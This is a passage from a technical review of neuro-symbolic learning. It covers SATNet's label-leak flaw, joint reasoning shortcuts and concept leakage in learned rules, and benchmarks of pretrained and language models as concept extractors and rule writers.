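Chang, Flokas and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem*, found the flaw in the published code. The training loss compared the whole completed board with the solution, including the cells already filled. This is harmless with numerical inputs, because the layer copies those cells unchanged and their loss is zero. With images, the copied values come from the digit reader, so the loss compares the reader's answers directly with the correct digits. An average puzzle has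 36.2 filled cells, so the training set supplied about 326,000 digit annotations.

Chang and colleagues removed the filled cells from the loss and repeated the experiment ten times. Accuracy on numerical puzzles stayed at 97.6%, but accuracy on visual puzzles fell to zero. Even with the leaked annotations, eight of the ten visual runs had failed. In the two that succeeded, the network learned to classify digits before it began to solve puzzles.

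They also proposed a much easier test, in which the system has to identify the digit in a single image through the SATNet layer. Some configurations did no better than chance. Careful tuning, which included making the digit reader learn more slowly than the layer, raised accuracy to 99%.

Topan, Rolnick and Si (2021), in *Techniques for Symbol Grounding with SATNet*, partly solved the problem without using the leaked annotations. Their method has three main steps:

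1. A separate network sorts the digit images into nine groups by appearance, and a smaller network learns to reproduce the grouping.
2. The SATNet layer trains on these unnamed groups, with a loss that rewards each group for matching any one of the nine digits in the solutions.
3. Once a consistent matching emerges, the method fixes it and trains the whole system in the ordinary way.

The second step works because the rules of Sudoku treat all digits alike, so the layer can learn the rules whatever names the groups are given. The solutions for the empty cells then show which group is which digit.

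| Visual Sudoku experiment | Leaked annotations? | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Original result | yes | 63.2% |
| Chang and colleagues, average of ten runs | yes | 11.9% |
| Chang and colleagues, average of ten runs | no | 0% |
| Topan and colleagues, original method with corrected code | yes | 66.5% |
| Topan and colleagues, with grouping | no | 64.8% |

The corrected code fixed a bug in the gradient calculation and changed how the digit reader received its training signal. Much of the variation that Chang and colleagues observed between runs therefore came from the implementation.

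The repair needs about 88% of the images to be in the right group, and four of ten grouping runs fell short of that. It also requires knowing in advance that there are nine groups. Handwritten digits are easy to group by appearance, but a pedestrian in a traffic scene is much harder to isolate. These results date from 2019 to 2021. The 2026 results on small visual Sudokus described earlier are much better, but those systems were given the rules.

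### When wrong concepts and wrong rules cancel

SATNet's failure without the leak was easy to see, but a system that learns its own rules can also get every training label right while learning the wrong concepts and the wrong rules. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) call this a *joint reasoning shortcut* in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*.

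Their main example asks whether the sum of two handwritten digits is odd. Suppose the training set contains every kind of pair except an even digit followed by an odd one. The extractor could output 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd digit, and the inference layer could subtract the second output from the first:

| Digits | Correct label | Extractor's output | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|
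| even, even | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| odd, odd | 0 | 1, 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| odd, even | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| even, odd (not in training) | 1 | 0, 1 | 0 − 1 = −1 |

The model is right on all the training data, but its answer for the missing kind of pair isn't even a valid label.

This failure cannot occur if the correct rule is fixed in advance and the same network reads both digits. The (odd, even) pairs force the extractor to read any odd digit and any even digit as numbers of opposite parity, so their sum is odd in either order. The extractor may still misread the digits, but the predicted label is correct for the missing pairs too.

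#### Correct up to renaming

Without given rules or annotations, the learned concepts have no names. Bortolotti and colleagues therefore count a model as intended if its concepts are correct up to renaming and its rules compensate for the new names. Write g for the true concepts and β* for the true rule. The extractor's output c and the learned rule β must satisfy

c = ψ(π(g)) and β(c) = β*(π⁻¹(ψ⁻¹(c))).

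Here π may reorder the concepts, and ψ may rename each concept's values, as long as no two values get the same name. One model, trained only on digit sums, used the symbol 0 for the digit 4 and the symbol 1 for the digit 3. Its table gave the sum of symbols 0 and 1 as 7, which is correct because they stand for 4 and 3.

This standard is looser than the one for fixed rules. The XOR extractor that swaps 0 and 1 meets it, because swapping the two names back recovers the digits and the rule. But someone still has to compare the outputs with annotated images to find the right names.

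#### When the labels determine both

The number of deterministic joint shortcuts is

Σ 𝟙[β(α(g)) = β*(g) for every g in the training data] − C.

The sum runs over all pairs of a concept map α and a rule β, and C is the number of intended pairs. Bortolotti and colleagues proved that if the formula gives zero, every model that maximizes the likelihood of the training labels has the intended concepts and rules, up to renaming. The theorem uses the same assumptions as the fixed-rule theorem in the section on digit sums.

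One of those assumptions is extremality, which prevents a model from gaining by mixing concepts that lead to different labels. Deep Symbolic Learning satisfies it, but a linear layer followed by a softmax may not. Such a layer also never assigns a label a probability of exactly 1, so it can only approach the optimum. Bortolotti and colleagues checked pairs of concept combinations for a bottleneck model trained on digit sums. Extremality held for 95% of the pairs, and the largest violation was 0.0014.

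#### How many joint shortcuts there are

Suppose only the digits 0 to 3 exist, the label is the parity of their sum, and the training set includes every pair. If the parity rule is fixed and the same network reads both digits, the extractor must either preserve the parity of every digit or reverse it for every digit. Each option allows 2⁴ = 16 maps, so there are 32 maps in total, of which 31 are shortcuts.

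If the rule is a learned table with 16 entries, the extractor only has to avoid giving an even and an odd digit the same symbol:

| Concept map | Number of maps | Unused table entries | Map-and-table pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four digits separate (intended) | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| Two even or two odd digits merged | 48 | 7 | 48 × 2⁷ = 6,144 |
| Both even and both odd digits merged | 12 | 12 | 12 × 2¹² = 49,152 |

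That makes 55,296 joint shortcuts. Bortolotti and colleagues report 63 shortcuts with the fixed rule and about 111,000 joint ones. Their figures are about twice as high, apparently because they also include extractors that swap the positions of the two digits.

Most of this difference comes from table entries the model never uses. If we ignore those entries, 60 joint shortcuts remain, about twice as many as with the fixed rule. The gap grows with the number of digits. For eight digits, the paper reports about 262,000 shortcuts with the fixed rule and 5 × 10²⁰ joint shortcuts, or 4.2 million if we ignore unused entries.

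### What the models learned

Bortolotti and colleagues compared DeepProbLog, which had the correct rules, with models that learned their own. None had concept annotations, and in the digit tasks each model processed the two images separately. To score the concepts, they first matched each learned symbol to the digit it fitted best. To score the rules, they fed the true concepts, renamed in the same way, into the learned layer and checked the labels. The table gives F1 scores for digit sums and for their parity, with every pair of digits in the training data:

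| Model | Sum: concepts | Sum: rules | Parity: labels | Parity: concepts | Parity: rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog, rules given | 0.99 | – | 0.99 | 0.43 | – |
| Concept bottleneck model | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| Deep Symbolic Learning | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.07 | 0.52 |
| The same with probabilistic logic | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| Self-explaining neural network | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.53 |

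On sums, which allow no joint shortcuts, two of the models learned the rules perfectly. On parity, all the learned rules scored near chance.

The concept score of 0.07 suggests that Deep Symbolic Learning used one symbol for all even digits and another for all odd digits. Such an extractor would identify two digits out of ten, with an average F1 of 0.067 and a collapse score of 0.80, exactly the collapse score observed. This is a reasonable way to solve the task, which depends only on whether each digit is even or odd. It becomes a problem only if someone wants to reuse the extractor as a digit reader or learn the rule from the table, which has meaningful entries for only four of its 100 combinations.

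The models also failed on Clevr, a task with images of two to four simple objects. Its three classes depend on rules such as "a large cube and a large cylinder". The bottleneck model scored 0.99 on labels, 0.19 on concepts and 0.01 on rules. DeepProbLog, which was given the correct rules, scored only 0.25 on concepts.

### Right concepts, wrong rules

Reconstruction, the entropy penalty and contrastive learning help when the rules are fixed, but on the parity task they didn't improve the bottleneck model's concepts or learned rules, even in combination. Contrastive learning stopped the extractor from merging digits, but the separated symbols still didn't correspond to the right digits.

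Concept annotations improved both modules, but they didn't fully determine the rules. Bortolotti and colleagues tested this on the version of the parity task with no (even, odd) pairs in training. They annotated all the digits, trained the inference layer directly on true concepts and their labels, or did both:

| Concepts annotated | Rules trained directly | Labels, familiar pairs | Labels, missing pairs | Rules, missing pairs |
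|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.47 |
| no | yes | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| yes | no | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| yes | yes | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.69 |

The third row shows that the inference layer can learn the wrong rules even when the extractor is trained to name every digit. The layer has separate weights for each combination of digits, and 25 of the 100 combinations never occur in training, so the data don't determine what the layer should do with them.

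The rule scores in the second and fourth rows are harder to interpret. In the second row, the extractor may have merged so many digits that matching its symbols to the true ones scrambled a correct rule before the test. In the fourth row, the score varied by 0.27 between runs.

Learned rules can also be wrong when two concepts always occur together in the training data. If every training image with a red light also shows a stopped car, the inference layer can learn to stop for either one. Correct annotations for both concepts don't show which one the rule should use.

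Bortolotti and colleagues cite a more hopeful theoretical result from concurrent work by Goyal and colleagues, which proves that a bottleneck model with a sparsity penalty can recover the intended concepts from labels.

### Information that leaks through concept scores

A learned layer can also misuse concepts that the extractor identifies correctly. Suppose engineers annotate only "red light", although the car must also stop for pedestrians. The extractor could give these scores:

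| Scene | Score for "red light" | Concept, threshold 0.5 | Label, threshold 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road | 0.1 | no red light | go |
| Pedestrian | 0.4 | no red light | stop |
| Red light | 0.9 | red light | stop |

The concept and the label are both always right, but the score for "red light" also carries information about pedestrians, and the label depends on that information. Researchers call this *leakage*. A person who reads the score as a 40% chance of a red light would misunderstand why the model stops. An inference layer with the fixed rule "stop if and only if there is a red light" couldn't apply a second threshold to the score, so it would wrongly output "go" for the pedestrian, but this error would at least expose the missing concept.

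*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) distinguishes two types of leakage, in which predicted concept scores carry extra information about either the label or other concepts. The first type is present if I(ĉ; y) > I(c; y), where c is the true concept, ĉ is its predicted score, y is the label, and the mutual information I measures how much one variable reveals about another. Weak concept supervision makes leakage more likely. The paper argues that leakage is impossible if the extractor is trained without the label and passes on only yes-or-no values.

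Such values can lower accuracy when the list of concepts is incomplete, as in the pedestrian example. Concept embedding models represent each concept with a list of numbers to avoid this trade-off, but *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that this tends to increase leakage. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) found the same pattern in one training run per model. Leakage about the label was 0.052 for an ordinary bottleneck model and 0.098 for an embedding model. It was 0.002 for another design, ECBM, which predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts, so the low figure doesn't mean that the concepts explain the label.

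*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses two behavioural tests for leakage. The first shuffles the concepts, which should reduce accuracy to chance. The second replaces the predicted concepts with the true ones, which shouldn't make the labels worse if the label layer relies on what the concepts mean. The paper's model, LC-CBM, showed no sign of leakage, although it represents dependencies between concepts. An existing model, LF-CBM, leaked strongly because its label layer uses continuous concept scores.

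### What fixed rules provide

Rules written in advance give the concepts names that don't depend on the extractor, and they cover combinations that never occur in training. They also let engineers change the rules later, as in the ambulance example, without first working out which output stands for pedestrians. But someone has to write the rules correctly. The next section looks at whether language models can do this.

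A learned layer can discover a rule nobody knows, but it needs data on every relevant combination. A truth table quickly becomes impractical as concepts are added. Two digits need 100 entries, while the 21 concepts in the driving task need more than two million for each of the four actions. Bortolotti and colleagues couldn't run Deep Symbolic Learning on that task because the tables were too large for their computing resources.

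On real driving scenes, a bottleneck model with a linear layer could be trained, and it scored 0.62 on actions, 0.43 on concepts and 0.42 on rules. DeepProbLog, which had the correct rules, scored 0.69 on actions and 0.44 on concepts, so having the right rules improved the actions but made almost no difference to the concepts.

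## Pretrained models as concept extractors and as authors of the rules

A predictor with fixed rules needs someone to write them and an extractor whose outputs have the meanings the rules rely on. Models pretrained on large collections of text and images may help with both. A *vision-language model*, which accepts images as well as text, can identify the concepts in an image. A language model can turn a plain-English description into a formula.

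### Prompting for concepts instead of training an extractor

In *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*, Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025) argue that engineers should usually stop training extractors from scratch. They propose prompting a pretrained model for the concepts and passing its answers to an ordinary program. For the car, engineers would prompt the model to report whether the image shows a red light and whether it shows a pedestrian, and one line of Python would turn the answers into "stop" or "go". This method doesn't use the labels, so they can't push the extractor towards a shortcut.

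Pretraining may produce good concepts because, as Marconato and colleagues point out, a model probably has to separate elementary properties, such as colour and shape, to match a vast number of images to their captions. Pretraining would then work like concept annotation combined with training on many tasks.

Stein and colleagues compared prompting with two methods that train the extractor on labels, Scallop and ISED. They prompted GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and open models from the Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 VL, InternVL 2.5 and Phi 3.5 families. The table gives the accuracy of the best trained system minus that of the best prompted one:

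| Task | Difference |
|---|---|
| Sum of five handwritten digits | +11 points |
| Handwritten arithmetic | +25 points |
| Plant species from a photograph of a leaf | +31 points |
| Questions about scenes of simple objects | −15 points |
| Family relationships described in a text | −39 points |

The trained systems won three of the five comparisons, but larger prompted models generally did better than smaller ones. The differences also exaggerate how much better the trained extractors recognised concepts, because one misread digit usually makes the whole sum wrong. If both systems read digits almost perfectly, two or three extra misreadings per hundred digits are enough to produce an 11-point gap.

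Part of the trained systems' advantage came from fitting the peculiarities of a dataset. In one sum, the last digit was a 2 that looked more like a 1. Gemini read it as a 1, but Scallop's extractor read it correctly, and Stein and colleagues suspect that the extractor had memorised the image. When they added slight noise to the handwritten arithmetic, accuracy fell by 21 points for the trained system and by 6 for the prompted one.

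### Correct labels from concepts that people can't see

Stein and colleagues then examined the problems that Scallop got right and the prompted Gemini got wrong. On these problems, Scallop's extractor produced correct concepts for none of the family problems, 14% of the object scenes and 16% of the leaf photographs, so better concept recognition cannot explain most of Scallop's advantage.

Stein and colleagues call this *symbol hallucination*. It can come from a reasoning shortcut or from a faulty program, which may reach the right answer only when given wrong concepts. In one problem about family relationships, Gemini extracted the correct relationships, but the program couldn't deduce the answer from them. Scallop's extractor wrongly output that Benjamin was Timothy's son, and the program used this to reach the right answer.

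The leaf program is a decision tree, taken from a plant database, that identifies a species by the edge, shape and texture of its leaves. A folded leaf from a species with elliptical leaves can look oblong in a photograph, but the program finds the right species only if the extractor outputs "elliptical". People recruited online disagreed with Scallop's extractor about the edge in 59% of cases and about the shape in 60%. They hardly agreed with one another about texture, so the photographs probably don't show it clearly.

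These figures cover only problems on which the prompted system failed, so they don't measure how often a trained extractor is wrong overall. Marconato and colleagues' survey describes symbol hallucination as a failure of prompted models, but in this experiment it occurred in the trained extractor. A prompted model can also misread a concept, but no training label reinforces the mistake.

### How reliably pretrained models recognise named concepts

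Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, compared the annotations of three pretrained models with those of experts. CLIP scores how well an image matches a phrase, Grounding DINO locates objects described in words, and LLaVA-Phi3 answers questions about an image. The table gives average precision, which falls with false detections, followed by average recall, which falls with missed concepts:

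| Images | CLIP | Grounding DINO | LLaVA-Phi3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-generated 3D shapes | 0.32, 0.30 | 0.18, 0.64 | 0.13, 0.13 |
| Celebrity faces | 0.58, 0.65 | 0.56, 0.54 | 0.69, 0.67 |
| Birds | 0.53, 0.58 | 0.97, 0.90 | 0.92, 0.66 |

The models performed worst on the simplest pictures. Their training data surely included colours and shapes, so Debole and colleagues suspect that the problem was the scenes' artificial look.

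Larger models of the same period also had trouble with simple geometry. *Bongard in Wonderland* (Wüst, Woydt and colleagues, 2024) tested them on Bongard problems, in which the solver must find the rule that separates six diagrams on the left from six on the right. In one test, the models received both concepts, such as clockwise and anticlockwise spirals, and had to say which one applied to each diagram. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best, but classified all twelve diagrams correctly in only 30 of the 100 problems.

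That standard is strict, because a model that classified 90% of single diagrams correctly, with independent errors, would get all twelve right only 28% of the time. But some of the errors were systematic. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet called almost every spiral clockwise. In another problem, the models had to locate a circle relative to a cavity in a shape, but their answers tended to follow the circle's position in the whole picture.

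OpenAI's o1 found the most rules, solving 43 of 100 problems on average. It solved 44 problems in at least two of three attempts, but it also classified every diagram correctly and included the right rule when asked to suggest several for only 14 of them. A model can therefore state a correct rule without reliably recognising the concepts in it.

These models all date from early 2025 or earlier, and several newer generations have appeared since. The results are a reason to check a model's concepts before relying on them, but they don't show what the models of late 2026 can recognise.

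### Adding a few expert annotations

A pretrained model can be useful even when its answers about named concepts are poor. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts Worth Having*, ignore those answers and use only the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the images internally. Experts annotate 340 images, and a statistical method called a *Gaussian process* extends their annotations to similar images. It measures the similarity of two images whose embeddings are a distance d apart as proportional to

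exp(−d² / 2ρ²),

where ρ is a scale learned from the data. If ρ is 1, the similarity is 0.61 at a distance of 1 and only 0.01 at a distance of 3, so nearby annotated images have by far the most influence.

The table compares the concept F1 scores of four approaches. The first uses no expert annotations, and the next two use 340 annotated images, between 0.7% and 7% of each training set:

| Images | Best model with pretrained annotations only | Ordinary extractor, 340 images | Gaussian process on CLIP, 340 images | Ordinary extractor, all images |
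|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D shapes | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Celebrity faces | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Skin lesions | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Birds | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.86 |

The Gaussian process also had the advantage of choosing which concepts the experts should annotate next, but Debole and colleagues report that it still outperformed its competitors when those concepts were chosen at random.

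On the 3D shapes, CLIP's embeddings separated the concepts well, but CLIP named them poorly. It lacked a reliable link between the names and the groups of images, and the prototypes in an earlier section supply such a link.

The model that scored 0.57 on the 3D shape concepts still had a label F1 of 0.96, presumably because its learned label layer could compensate for poor concepts.

### From a description to a circuit

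Bortolotti and colleagues studied the other change, in which a language model writes the prior knowledge K. Their benchmark, auto-nesy-bench (October 2026), has 18 tasks, including the driving task, digit sums, Sudoku and the Warcraft maps. Each test has five steps:

1. A prompt gives the language model a description of the task in plain English and a list of variables with their meanings.
2. The language model writes a formula, either directly or as a short Python program.
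3. Software checks the syntax, sends any error message back for correction and converts the result to a standard format.
4. A compiler turns the formula into a circuit for weighted model counting.
5. A semantic probabilistic layer trains with this circuit in place of the expert's.

Two formulas can look different and still be equivalent, so the benchmark compares the assignments that satisfy them. Assignments that satisfy both the generated formula and the expert's are true positives (TP). Those that satisfy only the generated formula are false positives (FP), and those that satisfy only the expert's are false negatives (FN). Precision is TP / (TP + FP), recall is TP / (TP + FN), and F1 combines the two. The benchmark counts these assignments exactly for up to 20 variables and approximately for more.

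For the car, the expert's rule allows four of the eight assignments. Suppose one language model writes only that a red light or a pedestrian implies stopping. This rule is too loose, because it also lets the car stop for no reason. Another writes the correct rule but adds that a red light and a pedestrian never occur together, which makes it too strict:

| Rule | Assignments allowed | Precision | Recall | F1 |
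|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Too loose | 5 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.89 |
| Too strict | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.86 |

The two faulty rules have similar F1 scores but cause different errors in a layer that enforces them. Suppose an image shows both a red light and a pedestrian, and the network gives "red light", "pedestrian" and "stop" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9. With the expert's rule, the layer gives the correct combination of all three a probability of 73%. With the strict rule, that combination has a probability of zero however clear the image is, and the layer outputs a red light and no pedestrian, though the car still stops.

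The loose rule fails to correct a mistaken "stop" on an empty road. If the network gives the same three outputs probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.6, the expert's rule corrects the mistake, and the layer outputs "go" with no red light and no pedestrian, at 74%. With the loose rule, the most probable output is "stop" with no red light and no pedestrian, at 53%.

Using the rule as a penalty softens both errors, since a penalty forbids nothing at test time.

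### How well language models write the rules

Bortolotti and colleagues tested 11 *open-weight* language models, whose parameters anyone can download, with 8 to 117 billion parameters. The table shows seven of them, with scores averaged over five output formats and two styles of prompt:

| Language model | F1 | Recall | Syntax errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.79 | 0.84 | 8% |
| Gemma 4, 31B | 0.71 | 0.78 | 4% |
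| Qwen3, 32B | 0.66 | 0.71 | 14% |
| OLMo 3 Think, 32B | 0.57 | 0.68 | 15% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Llama, 70B | 0.41 | 0.53 | 28% |
| Qwen3, 8B | 0.37 | 0.42 | 31% |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 0.04 | 0.16 | 56% |

Recall was generally higher than precision, so the generated rules were more often too loose than too strict. The jump from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4 suggests that scores like these go out of date quickly. The score of the best model, gpt-oss-120b, also depended heavily on the kind of problem, with an F1 of 0.96 on logic puzzles from an older benchmark but only 0.32 on a collection of combinatorial problems.

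More detailed descriptions raised the average F1 from 0.33 to 0.46, so the user's knowledge of the task still matters. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised it from 0.44 to 0.47. The output format had a larger effect: rules written with CPMpy, a Python library for constraints, averaged 0.58, compared with 0.36 for DIMACS, a format that replaces variable names with numbers. Yet DIMACS had the fewest syntax errors, 21% compared with 30% for CPMpy, which shows that a valid formula can still encode the wrong rule.

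A careful user could get better results than the averages over all formats. With CPMpy, detailed descriptions and step-by-step reasoning, gpt-oss-120b wrote a working formula for all 18 tasks, and 16 of these were equivalent to the expert's. OLMo 3 produced no usable result on six tasks, and the small Qwen3 model produced none on seven.

When a formula was usable, the predictor's F1 averaged less than 0.03 below that of a predictor with the expert's rule. Some drops had causes other than errors in the rules, as with the patterns of geometric shapes described earlier. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, three language models wrote rules equivalent to the expert's, but their predictors still scored 0.06 or 0.07 lower, perhaps because of the shape of the compiled circuits.

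The benchmark didn't include the strongest closed models, so its scores are not an upper limit for late 2026. It also gives every language model the complete list of variables, so it doesn't test grounding. Both gpt-oss-120b and the small Qwen3 model wrote rules for the driving task equivalent to the expert's. A predictor trained on actions alone with either rule would have the same deterministic shortcuts as one trained with the expert's, because the shortcuts depend on what the rule means, not who wrote it.

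### Does a separate symbolic layer still help?

Marra and colleagues (November 2026) defend using a separate symbolic layer even if a general model can recognise concepts and follow rules, mainly for reasons other than average accuracy. A symbolic program can act as a *shield*, which checks each proposed action and blocks or repairs any that break a rule. It can also do this during training, when a robot that learns by trial and error might otherwise cause harm.

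Marra and colleagues hypothesize that explicit rules could reduce what a network has to learn, so that a smaller model with less data would be enough. They also point out that SAT solvers can handle problems with millions of variables, and that the developers of frontier models already connect their models to solvers and proof checkers. It can be hard to meet several requirements at once with purely neural sampling, for example when a designed protein must have a certain charge and a certain number of each amino acid.

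Stein and colleagues reject training from scratch, but they too want to keep the symbolic program. In their experiments with Gemini 2.0 Flash on family relationships, when a program did the reasoning, accuracy stayed high as the problems required more steps. Accuracy was lower when the model reasoned step by step in text.

Langenfeld, Beger and colleagues (2026), in *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning*, provide evidence for the opposite view, although they favour a combination. They gave a language model the rule for a Bongard problem and asked it to write a Python program that classifies the diagrams. Some thresholds are hard to guess, such as how long and thin a shape must be to count as "elongated", so an optimiser fitted them to the example diagrams. The table gives the accuracy on diagrams held back from the examples:

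| Method | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers directly | 77.5% | 83.5% |
| Programs only | 72.7% | 82.1% |
| Programs, with direct answers when no program fits | 79.0% | 86.5% |

Programs alone did worse than the models' direct answers. Claude's programs did better than its direct answers on spatial puzzles (79% against 74%) but worse on number puzzles (76% against 88%). Langenfeld and colleagues explain that many number puzzles require a different way of dividing each picture into parts, which is hard to write as code. Stein and colleagues found that ChatGPT could write the wrong program for a question about an object scene, and warn that such code may do worse than plain prompting.

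The disagreement therefore depends partly on the task. Traffic law and arithmetic have exact rules that a program can apply without error, but "elongated" has no agreed definition, and imposing one can lose information. As general models improve, they will probably need less help to reach high accuracy. Accuracy doesn't replace a shield, though, because even a very high average doesn't guarantee that the next action is safe.

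Marra and colleagues acknowledge that a shield's guarantee depends on correct rules and correctly grounded concepts. Checking every output exactly may also take too much computation, in which case engineers may have to settle for bounds on the probability of an error.
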